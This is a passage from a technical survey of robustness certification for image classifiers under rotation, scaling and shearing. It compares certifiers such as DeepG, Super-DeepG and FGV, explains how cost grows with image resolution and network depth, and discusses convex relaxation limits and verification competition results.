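Cohen and colleagues chose many splits and runs that each take little compute. Their certifier, Super-DeepG, computes the same kind of single-plane bounds as DeepG, but it replaces DeepG's two slow parts, the linear program and the branch-and-bound search, with formulas that a graphics processor (GPU) can evaluate for all pixels at once.

The first formula relies on the fact that the best lower line must touch at least one sample. If it touched none, raising it slightly would shrink the average gap without crossing any sample. Super-DeepG therefore takes each sample in turn and finds the slopes for which a line through it stays below the others. Each sample to its right sets an upper limit on the slope, and each sample to its left sets a lower limit. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, no such line exists. Otherwise, the average gap is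 smallest at the upper limit if the sample lies to the left of the average angle, and at the lower limit if it lies to the right. The program computes one candidate per sample and keeps the one with the smallest average gap.

In DeepG's example, the first sample lies to the left of the average angle. The slopes from it to the other four samples are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9, so the line's slope can be at most −0.9, and the candidate is 1.07 − 0.9φ. The last sample gives the same line, and no valid line passes through any of the three samples between them. The closed form therefore gives the same solution as the linear program. With d parameters, the best plane touches d + 1 samples, and the program checks every group of that size.

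The second formula replaces the search for the largest violation. DeepG's search has to run step by step, because each cut depends on the results of the previous one. Super-DeepG cuts the split into N equal cells from the start, evaluates the gap at all their midpoints simultaneously, and allows for the largest possible change within half a cell. To match a tolerance of ε on a split of width h, it needs

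N ≥ Lh / (2ε).

For MNIST rotations with splits of 1° (about 0.017 radians), Cohen and colleagues found a largest Lipschitz constant of 29 per radian. A tolerance of 0.001 then requires about 247 cells (29 × 0.017 / 0.002). A step-by-step search may need fewer evaluations, but a GPU can evaluate all 247 cells in one pass.

The next table compares the two certifiers on 100 images per test. The percentages are shares of all test images, and the times are per image. Super-DeepG used ten samples per split.

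| Test | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30°, splits of 6° | 86% in 48.38 s | 86% in 0.13 s |
| MNIST, rotation up to 30°, splits of 1° | 98% in 210.72 s | 98% in 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10°, splits of 1° | 65% in 2,389.70 s | 65% in 1.90 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% | 69% in 248.13 s | 75% in 0.20 s |
| CIFAR-10, shearing up to 2% | 69% in 278.29 s | 69% in 0.18 s |

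In the second row, Super-DeepG is 526 times as fast as DeepG and certifies every image that the network classifies correctly. The new formulas account for only part of this speedup. DeepG ran on a CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that DeepG ran more slowly on their machine than in the original paper. Yang and colleagues had measured 19.12 seconds for DeepG on MNIST rotations, at the same 86%. Super-DeepG also gained speed by using fewer samples. On CIFAR-10 rotations, it took 7.58 seconds with the 1,000 samples that DeepG used. DeepG's search would have needed a redesign to use a GPU in the same way, so the effects of the formulas and the hardware are hard to separate.

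### Finer splits against extra planes

The first two rows of the table differ only in how finely they split the range and in their precision settings, and the certified share rises from 86% to 98%. The splits contribute far more to this rise than the settings, which have little effect. Cohen and colleagues found no significant improvement beyond ten samples, and only marginal gains from raising the number of mesh cells from 250 to 25,000.

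This happens because a smooth curve over a short split of width h departs from a straight line by an amount proportional to h². Splits six times narrower therefore reduce the gap by a factor of 36. At the kinks between grid cells, the gap shrinks only in proportion to h, but few pixels have a kink within a narrow split.

Cohen and colleagues compare Super-DeepG with the two-plane method of Batten and colleagues on MNIST rotations. When both methods use 6° splits, the two-plane method certifies more images, 91% against 86%, but takes 28.3 seconds instead of 1.14. With 1° splits, Super-DeepG certifies 98% in 0.40 seconds. Cohen and colleagues used published times for the two-plane method because they could not run the solver it requires. The comparison does not include the two-plane method with 1° splits, though it could not certify more than 98%, the maximum for this network.

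### Why finer splits do not rescue intervals

Intervals take less computation than planes but give looser bounds. FGV, the Fast Geometric Verifier of Yang and colleagues, tries to make up for this looseness with an enormous number of splits. The preimages and interpolation weights depend on the transformation and the image size but not on the pixel values, so FGV computes the weight intervals once for each split and reuses them for every image in a batch. It stores only the nonzero weight intervals, typically less than 1% of the total. It then propagates the pixel intervals through the network by interval arithmetic.

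For one batch of MNIST images, this reduced the time for computing rotation bounds from 33 seconds, with an earlier interval program, to 0.003 seconds. FGV was still 135 times as fast as that program when it ran on an ordinary processor, one image at a time. This speed makes splits of 0.0002° practical on CIFAR-10, or 100,000 splits for rotations of up to 10°.

Cohen and colleagues ran FGV on the CIFAR-10 rotation network from the DeepG experiments. Balunović and colleagues had trained this network on rotated images with worst-case pixel noise, but without interval bounds.

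| Certifier | Width of a split | Number of splits | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.002° | 10,000 | 6% | 0.57 s |
| FGV | 0.0002° | 100,000 | 19% | 5.39 s |
| FGV | 0.00002° | 1,000,000 | 23% | 44.40 s |
| FGV | 0.000002° | 10,000,000 | 23% | 443 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 20 | 65% | 1.90 s |

With ten million splits, FGV certifies about a third as many images as Super-DeepG does with twenty splits. Super-DeepG proves that the network is correct on at least 42 images that FGV leaves undecided, so FGV's failure to certify those images is not due to errors by the network.

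This is partly because intervals tighten more slowly than planes. A pixel's interval narrows only in proportion to h, because it must cover the pixel's whole change across the split. A plane follows that change, so its margin only has to cover the curvature.

The network then widens the intervals further. In each layer, interval arithmetic multiplies the half-widths of the inputs by the absolute values of the weights and sums the results, so positive and negative weights never cancel. For example, a neuron might have 100 inputs, half with weight 0.1 and half with weight −0.1. If every input rises by 0.001 across a split, the neuron's true output does not change, but interval arithmetic gives it a range of width 0.01, ten times that of each input. Three such layers can widen an interval a thousandfold. Linear bounds in κ avoid much of this widening, because the inputs' shared dependence on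 the angle cancels in the sum.

The widening explains why intervals need such narrow splits. With splits of 0.0002°, the widest pixel intervals that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 were about 0.00017, less than a twentieth of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The widening does not fully explain why the certified share stops rising. In exact arithmetic, splits ten times narrower should make the output intervals about ten times narrower, so every image with a positive margin throughout the range should pass once the splits are narrow enough.

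Cohen and colleagues report the plateau without giving a cause. Rounding errors may contribute at the finest CIFAR-10 splits, where even a preimage at the edge of the image moves by less than a millionth of a pixel. But rounding cannot fully explain the plateau, because FGV also stalls at 70% on MNIST rotations of up to 30°, where Super-DeepG reaches 98%. FGV reaches 70% with splits of 0.0025°, over which preimages near the edge move about a thousand times as far as they do at the finest CIFAR-10 splits.

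The same pattern appears for other transformations on CIFAR-10. FGV levels off at 24% for scaling and 23% for shearing, while Super-DeepG certifies 75% and 69%. Yang and colleagues also tested FGV on their own networks. For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, it certified 0.04% of the test set on a network trained only on rotated images, and 38.8% when training also included worst-case pixel noise. For shifts of up to two pixels on MNIST, it certified no images with either kind of training. The share of images that intervals can certify thus depends heavily on the network, and it is much higher when training includes the interval bounds.

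The gap can also be small without such training. On a network for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 48% of the images against shearing with Super-DeepG and 47% with FGV, which took about three times as long. For rotations of up to 5° on the same network, Super-DeepG certified 18%. FGV certified 10%, and it ran out of memory when they halved the width of its splits.

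## Why the cost grows with image resolution

Most published certificates are for images 28 or 32 pixels wide. ImageNet classifiers usually take images 224 pixels wide, and cameras produce images thousands of pixels wide. A larger image has more pixel values to bound, and the same rotation shifts its contents by more pixels.

### More pixels to bound

For each split, the front end computes a lower and an upper bound for every pixel in every colour channel. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values to bound, a CIFAR-10 image 3,072, a TinyImageNet image 12,288, and a 224×224 colour image 150,528. Doubling the side length m quadruples the number of values, so the work per split grows as m².

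The interval program of Mohapatra and colleagues handles one pixel after another, so its running time grows with the number of pixels. Yang and colleagues timed it on batches of 128 images. Computing the rotation bounds took 22.8 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 62.8 seconds for TinyImageNet images cropped to 56 by 56 pixels. The program took 2.8 times as long on the crops, which have 3.1 times as many pixels as the CIFAR-10 images.

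The growth can also be steeper. Durand and colleagues timed the two-plane method of Batten and colleagues on rotations of 5°. The Lipschitz search averaged 124 steps on both datasets, but the bounds took 88 seconds for an MNIST image and 910 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, ten times as long for 3.9 times as many input values. Durand and colleagues do not explain the difference.

While a GPU has spare capacity, the extra work at higher resolution adds little running time. FGV, the interval certifier of Yang and colleagues, took 0.0026 seconds for the CIFAR-10 batch and 0.0030 seconds for the TinyImageNet batch. But it needs much more memory to process all pixels in parallel, because it first computes a weight interval for every pairing of an output pixel with an original pixel, and only then discards the zeros. An m × m image has m⁴ pairings, which is about a million for m = 32, 17 million for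 m = 64 and 2.5 billion for m = 224. At four bytes for each interval limit, the table for m = 224 would take up 20 gigabytes for a single split. Computing the table in blocks would avoid this but lose some of the parallelism.

### The same angle moves pixels further

Rotating an image by a small angle Δθ, in radians, moves the preimage of a pixel at distance r from the centre by rΔθ pixels. The corners of an m × m image are furthest out, at r = m/√2, so a rotation of one degree moves the corner of a 28-pixel image by 0.35 pixels and the corner of a 224-pixel image by 2.8 pixels.

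This movement determines how tightly a pair of lines can enclose the pixel's value. While the preimage stays in a small part of one grid cell, the value is almost a linear function of the angle. If the preimage passes through three cells in one split, the value may rise and fall several times, and the lines must be far apart to enclose it. To keep the bounds equally tight at a higher resolution, the movement per split must stay within a fixed fraction of a pixel, so the number of splits grows in proportion to m. Since each split requires on the order of m² bounds, the total work for one parameter grows as m³.

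The table shows this for rotations of up to 10° in either direction, with splits narrow enough that the corner moves by at most 0.35 pixels.

| Image side m | Corner movement per degree | Splits | Pixels × splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.35 pixels | 20 | 16,000 |
| 32 | 0.39 pixels | 23 | 24,000 |
| 64 | 0.79 pixels | 46 | 190,000 |
| 224 | 2.8 pixels | 160 | 8,000,000 |

The number of critical angles under nearest-pixel rounding grows as m³ for the same reason.

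Scaling and shearing also move the outer pixels furthest. A shift moves every pixel equally, so the number of splits it needs depends on whether the user states the range in pixels or as a percentage of the image's width. A range of two pixels is the same movement at any resolution, but a range of 5% of the width is eight times as many pixels at m = 224 as at m = 28. Brightness and contrast changes don't move pixels, so they need no extra splits at higher resolution.

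When a camera turns sideways, even the centre of the image moves. According to Durand and colleagues' derivative, a small turn moves the preimage of the central pixel by f pixels per radian, where f is the focal length in pixels. For a camera with a 60° field of view and an image m pixels wide, f is about 0.87m. A one-degree turn moves the centre by 0.4 pixels at m = 28 and by 3.4 pixels at m = 224.

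### Low contrast offsets the movement

Movement changes a pixel's value only where neighbouring pixels differ. Durand and colleagues use the chain rule to bound the rate of change by

|∂I/∂u| · |∂u/∂κ| + |∂I/∂v| · |∂v/∂κ|,

where (u, v) is the preimage and I the interpolated value. Each term multiplies the local contrast, in brightness per pixel, by the speed of the preimage. For a rotation, the rate is at most r times the local contrast.

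Suppose a photograph shows a wall whose brightness rises evenly from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. Neighbouring pixels differ by 1/28 in a 28-pixel image and by 1/224 in a 224-pixel image. A pixel at the middle of the top edge is 14 pixels from the centre in the first image and 112 in the second, so rotation shifts it across 8 times as many pixels per radian in the second. Because the difference between neighbouring pixels is also 8 times smaller there, the pixel's value changes by 0.5 per radian in both images. The larger image therefore needs no extra splits, and the computation grows only as m².

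Now suppose the wall has a sharp vertical edge at that point, and the brightness jumps from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring pixels at either resolution. The pixel's value then goes from black to white over about 4° of rotation in the small image and half a degree in the large one. The m³ growth therefore comes from sharp edges and fine texture, especially far from the centre.

The Lipschitz constant for rotation also depends on image content. The largest that Cohen and colleagues report is 29 per radian on MNIST but 22.2 on CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-10 images are slightly larger. A likely reason is that MNIST digits are white strokes on black, while photographs tend to have softer edges.

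FGV's intervals don't narrow when contrast is low, because it multiplies each pixel value by its weight interval separately. For example, if a preimage moves sideways by 0.01 pixels within a patch of uniform grey with the value 0.5, the true value stays at 0.5. But the widths of the four weight intervals add up to 0.02, so FGV gives the pixel an interval of width 0.01. This width depends on the patch's brightness and the movement in pixels, so it grows with m even for a smooth scene. The range check in Singh and colleagues' program avoids this problem.

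Measurements by Yang and colleagues match this reasoning. The widest pixel interval in an image averaged 0.00085 on CIFAR-10 with splits of 0.001°, and 0.0079 on the TinyImageNet crops with splits of 0.005°. Per degree, the interval for the crops is 1.85 times that for CIFAR-10, which is close to the ratio of the image widths, 1.75.

### The network stage grows too

The back end also has more to compute, because a convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an m × m image, so its number of outputs grows as m². The CIFAR-10 network that Balunović and colleagues certified has 45,216 neurons. With the same layers and filters but 224 × 224 images, it would have 2.2 million. Its first fully connected layer would grow from about 600,000 weights to 30 million.

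As a result, the slowest step can change. In DeepG and other early certifiers, computing the pixel bounds took most of the time. In the FGV timings, propagating the bounds for one batch through the network took 0.0043 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.0179 seconds on TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, this was six times as long as computing the pixel bounds.

Memory grows in a similar way, though it depends on the network as well as the image. When Yang and colleagues used FGV's bounds during training, with 128 images per batch, memory use peaked at 236 megabytes on CIFAR-10 and 4,362 megabytes on TinyImageNet with a seven-layer network. A network for steering a car needed only 3,428 megabytes, although its input images have four times as many values as the TinyImageNet crops. The steering network's first three layers each roughly halve the height and width of the image, so it has about 107,000 neurons,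 compared with 628,000 in the TinyImageNet network. Shrinking the image early can therefore offset much of the extra memory that a higher resolution requires.

### Results on TinyImageNet

Cohen and colleagues compared Super-DeepG and FGV on a TinyImageNet network that had no special training against geometric transformations. It comes from a benchmark that *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes as having 17 convolutional and two fully connected layers and 64-by-64-pixel inputs. The network classified 59 of the 100 test images correctly. The table gives FGV's best result for each transformation.

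| Transformation | Super-DeepG: splits | Certified, time per image | FGV: splits | Certified, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 5° | 500 | 18% in 3.7 s | 50,000 | 10% in about 10 s |
| Scaling up to 2% | 200 | 36% in 4.3 s | 57,000 | 35% in 13 s |
| Shearing up to 2% | 133 | 48% in 3.2 s | 40,000 | 47% in 9 s |

The certified share falls as the pixels move further. Over the full range, the outermost pixels move by about 1.3 pixels for shearing, 1.8 for scaling and 7.9 for rotation. Larger movements make the proof harder, but they also make the network more likely to fail. Cohen and colleagues did not report an attack on this network, so each uncertified image could reflect a real failure of the network or only a failure of the proof.

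Super-DeepG's splits for rotation were 0.02° wide, compared with 1° on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The higher resolution explains little of this difference. Doubling the side from 32 to 64 pixels should require splits half as wide, but these were a fiftieth as wide. At 0.02°, even the corner moves by less than a fiftieth of a pixel, so the pixel bounds are very tight. The remaining looseness must arise mostly inside the network, which has 19 layers, compared with five in the CIFAR-10 network.

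These experiments are therefore not a controlled test of resolution, which would require the same scenes at several sizes and closely matched networks. Another comparison by Cohen and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. On networks trained with FGV's bounds, they chose the width of Super-DeepG's splits so that it certified about as many images as FGV. The splits were 2° wide on MNIST, 0.0125° on CIFAR-10 and 0.08° on TinyImageNet, which makes them about six times as wide on TinyImageNet as on CIFAR-10, even though TinyImageNet's images are larger.

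Memory was a firmer limit. FGV ran out of memory on a 32-gigabyte GPU at 100,000 splits on the TinyImageNet rotations, though it had completed ten million splits on the smaller CIFAR-10 network. Cohen and colleagues also state that DeepG and the two-plane method do not scale to TinyImageNet.

### The largest images so far

The largest images with a sound, deterministic certificate for interpolated rotation appear to be the road scenes used by Yang and colleagues, who cropped and shrank camera frames of 480 by 640 pixels to 66 pixels high and 200 wide. The network outputs a steering angle, so the certificate bounds that angle instead of confirming a label. For rotations of up to 2° in either direction, FGV took 0.11 seconds per image. On a normally trained network, the certified range was 180° wide and therefore useless. Training with FGV's bounds reduced it to 5.4°.

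More recent work has used smaller images, even when the intended application is aviation. Cohen and colleagues want to verify networks that detect runways during landing, but their largest test images come from TinyImageNet, and they leave runway detection to future work. Durand and colleagues certified a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible, but they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels to suit "the current scalability of formal verification techniques". They certified 16% of the test images against camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% against rotations of 1°, although the training data included random rotations of up to 10°.

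Shrinking the images makes the proof computationally feasible but changes what it covers. Durand and colleagues counted a runway as visible if it occupied more than 25 pixels of the small image and as absent if it occupied less than one. They left out everything in between, which would include many distant runways. In flight, the camera also tilts before the software shrinks the image, whereas the certificate covers images that are shrunk first and then transformed, which produces slightly different pixels.

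No comparable certificate seems to exist for 224×224 images. VeriVis checked images of that size, but only with nearest-pixel rounding. If running time grows with the cube of the side length, Super-DeepG's 3.7 seconds on TinyImageNet would become about 160 seconds, which is slow but feasible. Memory and loose bounds inside deep networks are probably the greater obstacles, since Super-DeepG certified only 18 of the 59 correctly classified images even at 64×64.

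*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) reports results for ImageNet classifiers with up to 152 layers. Its method, H²V, searches the transformation parameters for the worst case and estimates how fast the result can change between the points it has tried. If the estimate is too low, H²V can miss a failure and wrongly report the network as robust. Zhang and colleagues prove the method sound under certain conditions. Outside those conditions they rely on heuristics, and they found no wrong results on a large set of benchmarks.

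## Why the cost grows with network size

A larger image usually needs a larger network, but a larger network is harder to certify even at the same resolution. Each added neuron requires more arithmetic. The bounds also loosen from layer to layer, so a proof can fail in a deep network even when the front end has enclosed the pixel values almost exactly. Both effects depend on how the back end handles the ReLUs. A linear method handles the weighted sums between them without losing precision, because a weighted sum of linear functions is itself linear.

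### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

A ReLU takes an input z and returns y = max(0, z). If the certifier has shown that z is never negative over a split, y equals z. If it has shown that z is never positive, y is 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and a linear method represents it exactly.

An unstable ReLU has an input that can fall on either side of zero, say anywhere from −a to b. Its graph then has a bend at zero, which no set of linear constraints can follow exactly. The tightest convex set around the graph is a triangle, given by three constraints:

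y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ b(z + a) / (a + b).

At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to ab/(a + b). If the input ranges from −0.01 to 1, this error is at most 0.01. If it ranges from −1 to 1, the error can reach 0.5.

An example from Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, shows how such an error can spoil a proof. Their network computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1:

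max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The network has two hidden neurons. One computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the other passes x₂ through and is stable because x₂ is never negative. Suppose the result is the score of a wrong class and the true class always scores 1.2. The property holds because the wrong class never scores more than 1, so the margin is at least 0.2.

The input of the unstable neuron, x₁ − x₂, ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper side of its triangle is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives an upper bound of (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 on the wrong class's score, which reaches 1.5 when x₁ and x₂ both equal 1. The bound on the margin is then 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, and the proof fails. For these inputs, the neuron's true output is 0, but the triangle allows 0.5.

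### What each method costs

Interval propagation needs the least computation, about as much as two forward passes, one for the interval midpoints and one for the half-widths. In the example, it bounds both x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) between 0 and 1, so its upper bound on their sum is 2.

DeepPoly and a closely related method, CROWN, use backward linear bounds. They start from the quantity of interest, such as the margin, and replace each ReLU in the last hidden layer with a line above or below it, depending on the sign of its coefficient. This gives a linear function of the previous layer. They repeat the replacement layer by layer until they reach the pixels. Substituting the pixel planes then gives a linear function of κ, whose minimum over a split lies at one of the corners.

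The method needs the input range of every hidden neuron before it can draw these lines, and each range requires its own backward computation. For a network with n neurons in each of ℓ layers, the k-th layer needs about k − 1 multiplications of n × n matrices for the lower bounds and as many for the upper bounds. Each multiplication takes n³ steps, so the total is about ℓ²n³, while a forward pass takes ℓn². For n = 1,000 and ℓ = 10, the backward bounds take about as many steps as 10,000 forward passes. Doubling the width multiplies the number of steps for the bounds by eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by four. Convolutional layers need fewer steps because most of their weights are zero.

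A backward method keeps only one lower line per neuron. DeepPoly uses y ≥ 0 or y ≥ z, whichever leaves the smaller area between it and the upper line. A refinement called α-CROWN allows any line y ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1. According to *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), α-CROWN computes the neurons' input ranges, draws the lines, and substitutes backwards. It then adjusts every α to raise the final bound, and each round repeats the backward pass.

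A full linear program has a variable for every neuron and keeps all three sides of every triangle, so it is at least as tight as backward bounds that use the same input ranges. Tightening those ranges as well requires minimising and maximising each neuron's input separately. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that a practical network can have millions of neurons and so require millions of these sub-problems. In the example, the linear program is no tighter than the backward bounds because only the upper side of the triangle matters.

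Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound remove the error by treating the two sides of zero as separate cases. In the example, if x₁ ≤ x₂, the neuron returns 0 and the score is x₂. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the neuron returns x₁ − x₂ and the score is x₁. Neither score exceeds 1, so two cases complete the proof. But a second unstable neuron can turn two cases into four, and twenty can produce about a million. A good solver avoids most of these cases because it stops dividing a case as soon as the relaxed bound is positive. Every known exact method still takes exponential time in the worst case. Exact verification is NP-hard, and *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves under a standard assumption that small random changes to the weights do not remove the difficulty.

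| Method | Cost | Bound on the wrong class's score (true maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | about 2 forward passes | 2 |
| Backward linear bounds | about ℓn forward passes | 1.5 |
| Full linear program | up to 2 linear programs per neuron | 1.5 |
| Branch and bound | up to 2 cases per unstable neuron, multiplied together | 1 |

Exact search was already slow on small networks. Salman and colleagues note that Reluplex, a complete verifier from 2017, could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one example for a network with five input values and 300 neurons.

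### How looseness builds up with depth

The error at one layer widens the input ranges at the next, which makes the triangles there larger, so the error can grow quickly. Suppose that, for one image in a split, 100 neurons in a layer each have an input of 0, and that over the whole split their inputs range from −r to r. For this image all 100 neurons return 0, but the triangles allow each to return any value from 0 to r/2, independently of the others.

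If a neuron in the next layer gives half of these outputs the weight 0.1 and the other half −0.1, its true input is 0, but the relaxation allows anything from −2.5r to 2.5r. If every layer has this form, the range grows by a factor of 2.5 per layer and is about 100 times as wide after five layers. With interval arithmetic, it grows by a factor of 5 per layer, or about 3,000 in total. The full linear program does not prevent this growth, because it too treats the 100 errors as independent.

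In a trained network, many neurons have inputs that stay well away from zero, and these neurons add no error. But the computed ranges widen with depth, so more of them include zero. A neuron in a late layer may then count as unstable even though its input has the same sign for every real transformed image. Each such neuron loosens the bounds by adding a triangle to the relaxation, and it may double the number of cases in an exact branch-and-bound search.

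Splitting the parameter box more finely helps because it shrinks the ranges of all neurons together, which is probably why Super-DeepG needed such narrow splits on TinyImageNet. Chiu and colleagues describe the same relation for balls of pixel changes, where branch and bound helps a great deal at small radii but loses its effect as the radius grows, because the number of unstable neurons rises rapidly.

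### DeepG on residual networks

In 2019, Balunović and colleagues tried DeepG on two large CIFAR-10 networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They certified rotations of up to 2° in either direction.

| | ResNet-Tiny | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 312,000 | 558,000 |
| Accuracy on unrotated images | 83.8% | 40.2% |
| Computing the pixel bounds | 25 s | 25 s |
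| Network stage | 528 s | 1,652 s |
| Certified with DeepG's bounds | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Certified with interval bounds on the pixels | 1.3% | 77.8% |

The 25 seconds are an average over both networks, so DeepPoly took over 95% of the time on the smaller network and over 98% on the larger one. ResNet-18 has 1.8 times as many neurons and took 3.1 times as long, which is close to the square of 1.8. Two networks are too few to establish a growth rate, especially as they differ in both training and size.

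Roughly 76% of all test images were certified for ResNet-Tiny and 33% for ResNet-18, with misclassified images included in the total. Balunović and colleagues had trained ResNet-18 with a method that makes networks easier to certify, which explains why even interval bounds did well on it. This training also lowered its accuracy.

These times are now out of date. Cohen and colleagues built Super-DeepG into auto_LiRPA, a library that runs CROWN on a GPU. The transformation becomes the network's first layer, and the same program computes the pixel bounds and propagates them. For rotations on TinyImageNet, both stages together took about 7.5 milliseconds per split.

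Both groups used a Tesla V100, so faster hardware does not explain the change. Cohen and colleagues use CROWN-IBP as a faster alternative to CROWN. It bounds the hidden layers with intervals and runs the backward pass only for the final scores, which avoids a separate backward computation for every hidden neuron but gives looser bounds. The TinyImageNet and residual-network experiments use different networks and angles, so their times cannot be used to calculate a speedup factor.

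### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues used a great deal of computation to test whether a full linear program would close the gap left when backward bounds are too loose. They first showed that DeepPoly, CROWN and many other verifiers all approximate the same problem, in which each nonlinear function has its own convex relaxation. For ReLU networks, the tightest possible method of this kind is the full linear program over the triangles. They also proved that the same limit applies to verifiers that work on the dual problem, which replaces the constraints with penalties.

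They then solved the linear programs for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took more than 22 CPU-years. For each image, they looked for the largest ℓ∞ ball that the linear program could certify. Its radius was only slightly larger than the radius certified by a fast approximate method. The smallest radii at which an attack succeeded were 1.5 to 5 times those certified by the linear program.

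Most of this gap seems to come from relaxing each neuron separately rather than from a weak attack. Salman and colleagues also compared the share of images left uncertified with exact answers from a mixed-integer solver, and the linear program did not come much closer to those. More computing time cannot recover the loss unless the certifier changes the relaxation or splits the problem. The experiments concern pixel balls, but the limit applies equally when a rotation range is split, because the neurons are relaxed with the same triangles.

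### Relaxing neurons together

One way past the barrier is to use more information about the inputs of a neuron. The triangle relates the output only to the weighted sum z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relates it to all the values that enter the sum. In the example with the larger of two numbers, this adds the constraint

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂,

which is true because x₁ is at most 1. The score x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is then at most 1, and the proof succeeds without any splitting. In experiments on ERAN networks, a common set of test networks, a fast algorithm with such constraints surpassed the best possible result from triangles alone.

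Multi-neuron relaxations go further by constraining the outputs of several ReLUs jointly. Mao and colleagues found that even the strongest version, which computes the exact convex hull of every layer's inputs and outputs, fails on some networks.

Their counterexample starts with a layer of two neurons, with outputs u₁ and u₂. Over the input square, the layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but never the point halfway between them, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every output the layer can produce, but 0 at (1, 1). The convex hull of the layer's outputs must include (1, 1), so the relaxation cannot prove any positive lower bound. Mohapatra and colleagues had the same problem in image space, where the average of several rotated copies may not be a rotated copy.

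Relaxing several layers jointly does not remove the obstacle. For any fixed fraction of the layers less than the whole network, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which the joint relaxation has an arbitrarily large error. They call this a universal convex barrier, and all their proofs are machine-checked.

Multi-neuron relaxations still have provable advantages over the triangle relaxation. The triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers. With the layer-by-layer convex hull, every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some network that gets exact bounds. The construction uses the exact answer, so it shows that exact bounds are possible but does not give an algorithm.

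The second advantage of layer-by-layer hulls is that branch and bound can stop earlier. With triangles, the search generally has to continue until every neuron is stable. With hulls, it can stop as soon as the set of activations in each layer is convex, which may happen while some neurons are still unstable. Hulls never require more cases than triangles, and Mao and colleagues give an example where they require exponentially fewer. But the hulls take a lot of computation in a large network, so having fewer cases may not save time.

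### The scale that verifiers reach now

Semidefinite programming also captures how neurons depend on each other. It adds a variable for the product of every pair of activations, so 10,000 neurons require on the order of 100 million entries. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons, even after recent improvements in solvers and hardware. The MNIST network that Balunović and colleagues used is just within that limit, with 9,618 neurons, but their four-layer CIFAR-10 network exceeds it, with 45,216. Linear bound propagation scales to millions of neurons, though its bounds are generally looser.

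Chiu and colleagues try to get some of the tightness without the extra computation. Their method keeps the structure of bound propagation but uses conditions derived from semidefinite programming to choose tighter linear bounds. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it raised certified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over earlier methods. These results are for ℓ₂ balls, which limit the sum of the squared pixel changes. Enclosing such a ball in a box of intervals gives especially loose bounds because the box includes many inputs outside the ball.

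A yearly competition compares the leading verifiers on equal-cost hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with branch and bound on a GPU, won with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points. NeuralSAT scored 1,430.2 and PyRAT 1,228.4. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for the rest. The organisers concluded that the best tools were converging on this combination of linear bound propagation and branch and bound.

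Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again, in a field of thirteen tools. Vibecheck, a newcomer that a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second, followed by PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck also relies on bound propagation, α-CROWN's adjustable lines and a GPU branch-and-bound search. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that looks for counterexamples and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, finished ninth.

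The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Its size alone is weak evidence of what verifiers can prove, because some of the problems change only a single pixel. The TinyImageNet problems are closer to what a geometric certifier needs to solve, and they allow a verifier an average of about 100 seconds for each set of images. At that rate, the 500 splits that Super-DeepG used for one rotated image would take about 14 hours.

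One benchmark in the competition, MetaRoom, does involve a moving camera. Verifiers must certify classifiers of indoor scenes that have four or six convolutional layers and take images of 32 by 56 pixels. The benchmark encloses each pixel in an interval and uses tiny movements, such as a turn of 0.00025° in either direction. Covering 2° in either direction with pieces of that width would take 8,000 proofs per image.

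## Why separate certificates do not add up to a joint one

Most of the certificates so far cover one transformation at a time. A camera that tilts often moves closer or further away too, so a user may want a joint certificate, a single proof covering every combination of the allowed angles and scaling factors. Certifying rotation and scaling separately does not give a joint certificate, even when both results are correct.

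### Two lines through a rectangle

Suppose the parameter box allows rotations of up to 10° in either direction and scaling factors from 0.9 to 1.1. Each combination of angle and factor is a point in a rectangle. The rotation certificate fixes the factor at 1, so it covers only a line through the middle of the rectangle. The scaling certificate fixes the angle at 0° and covers only a second line, perpendicular to the first. Neither covers the corner where the image is both rotated by 10° and enlarged by 10%.

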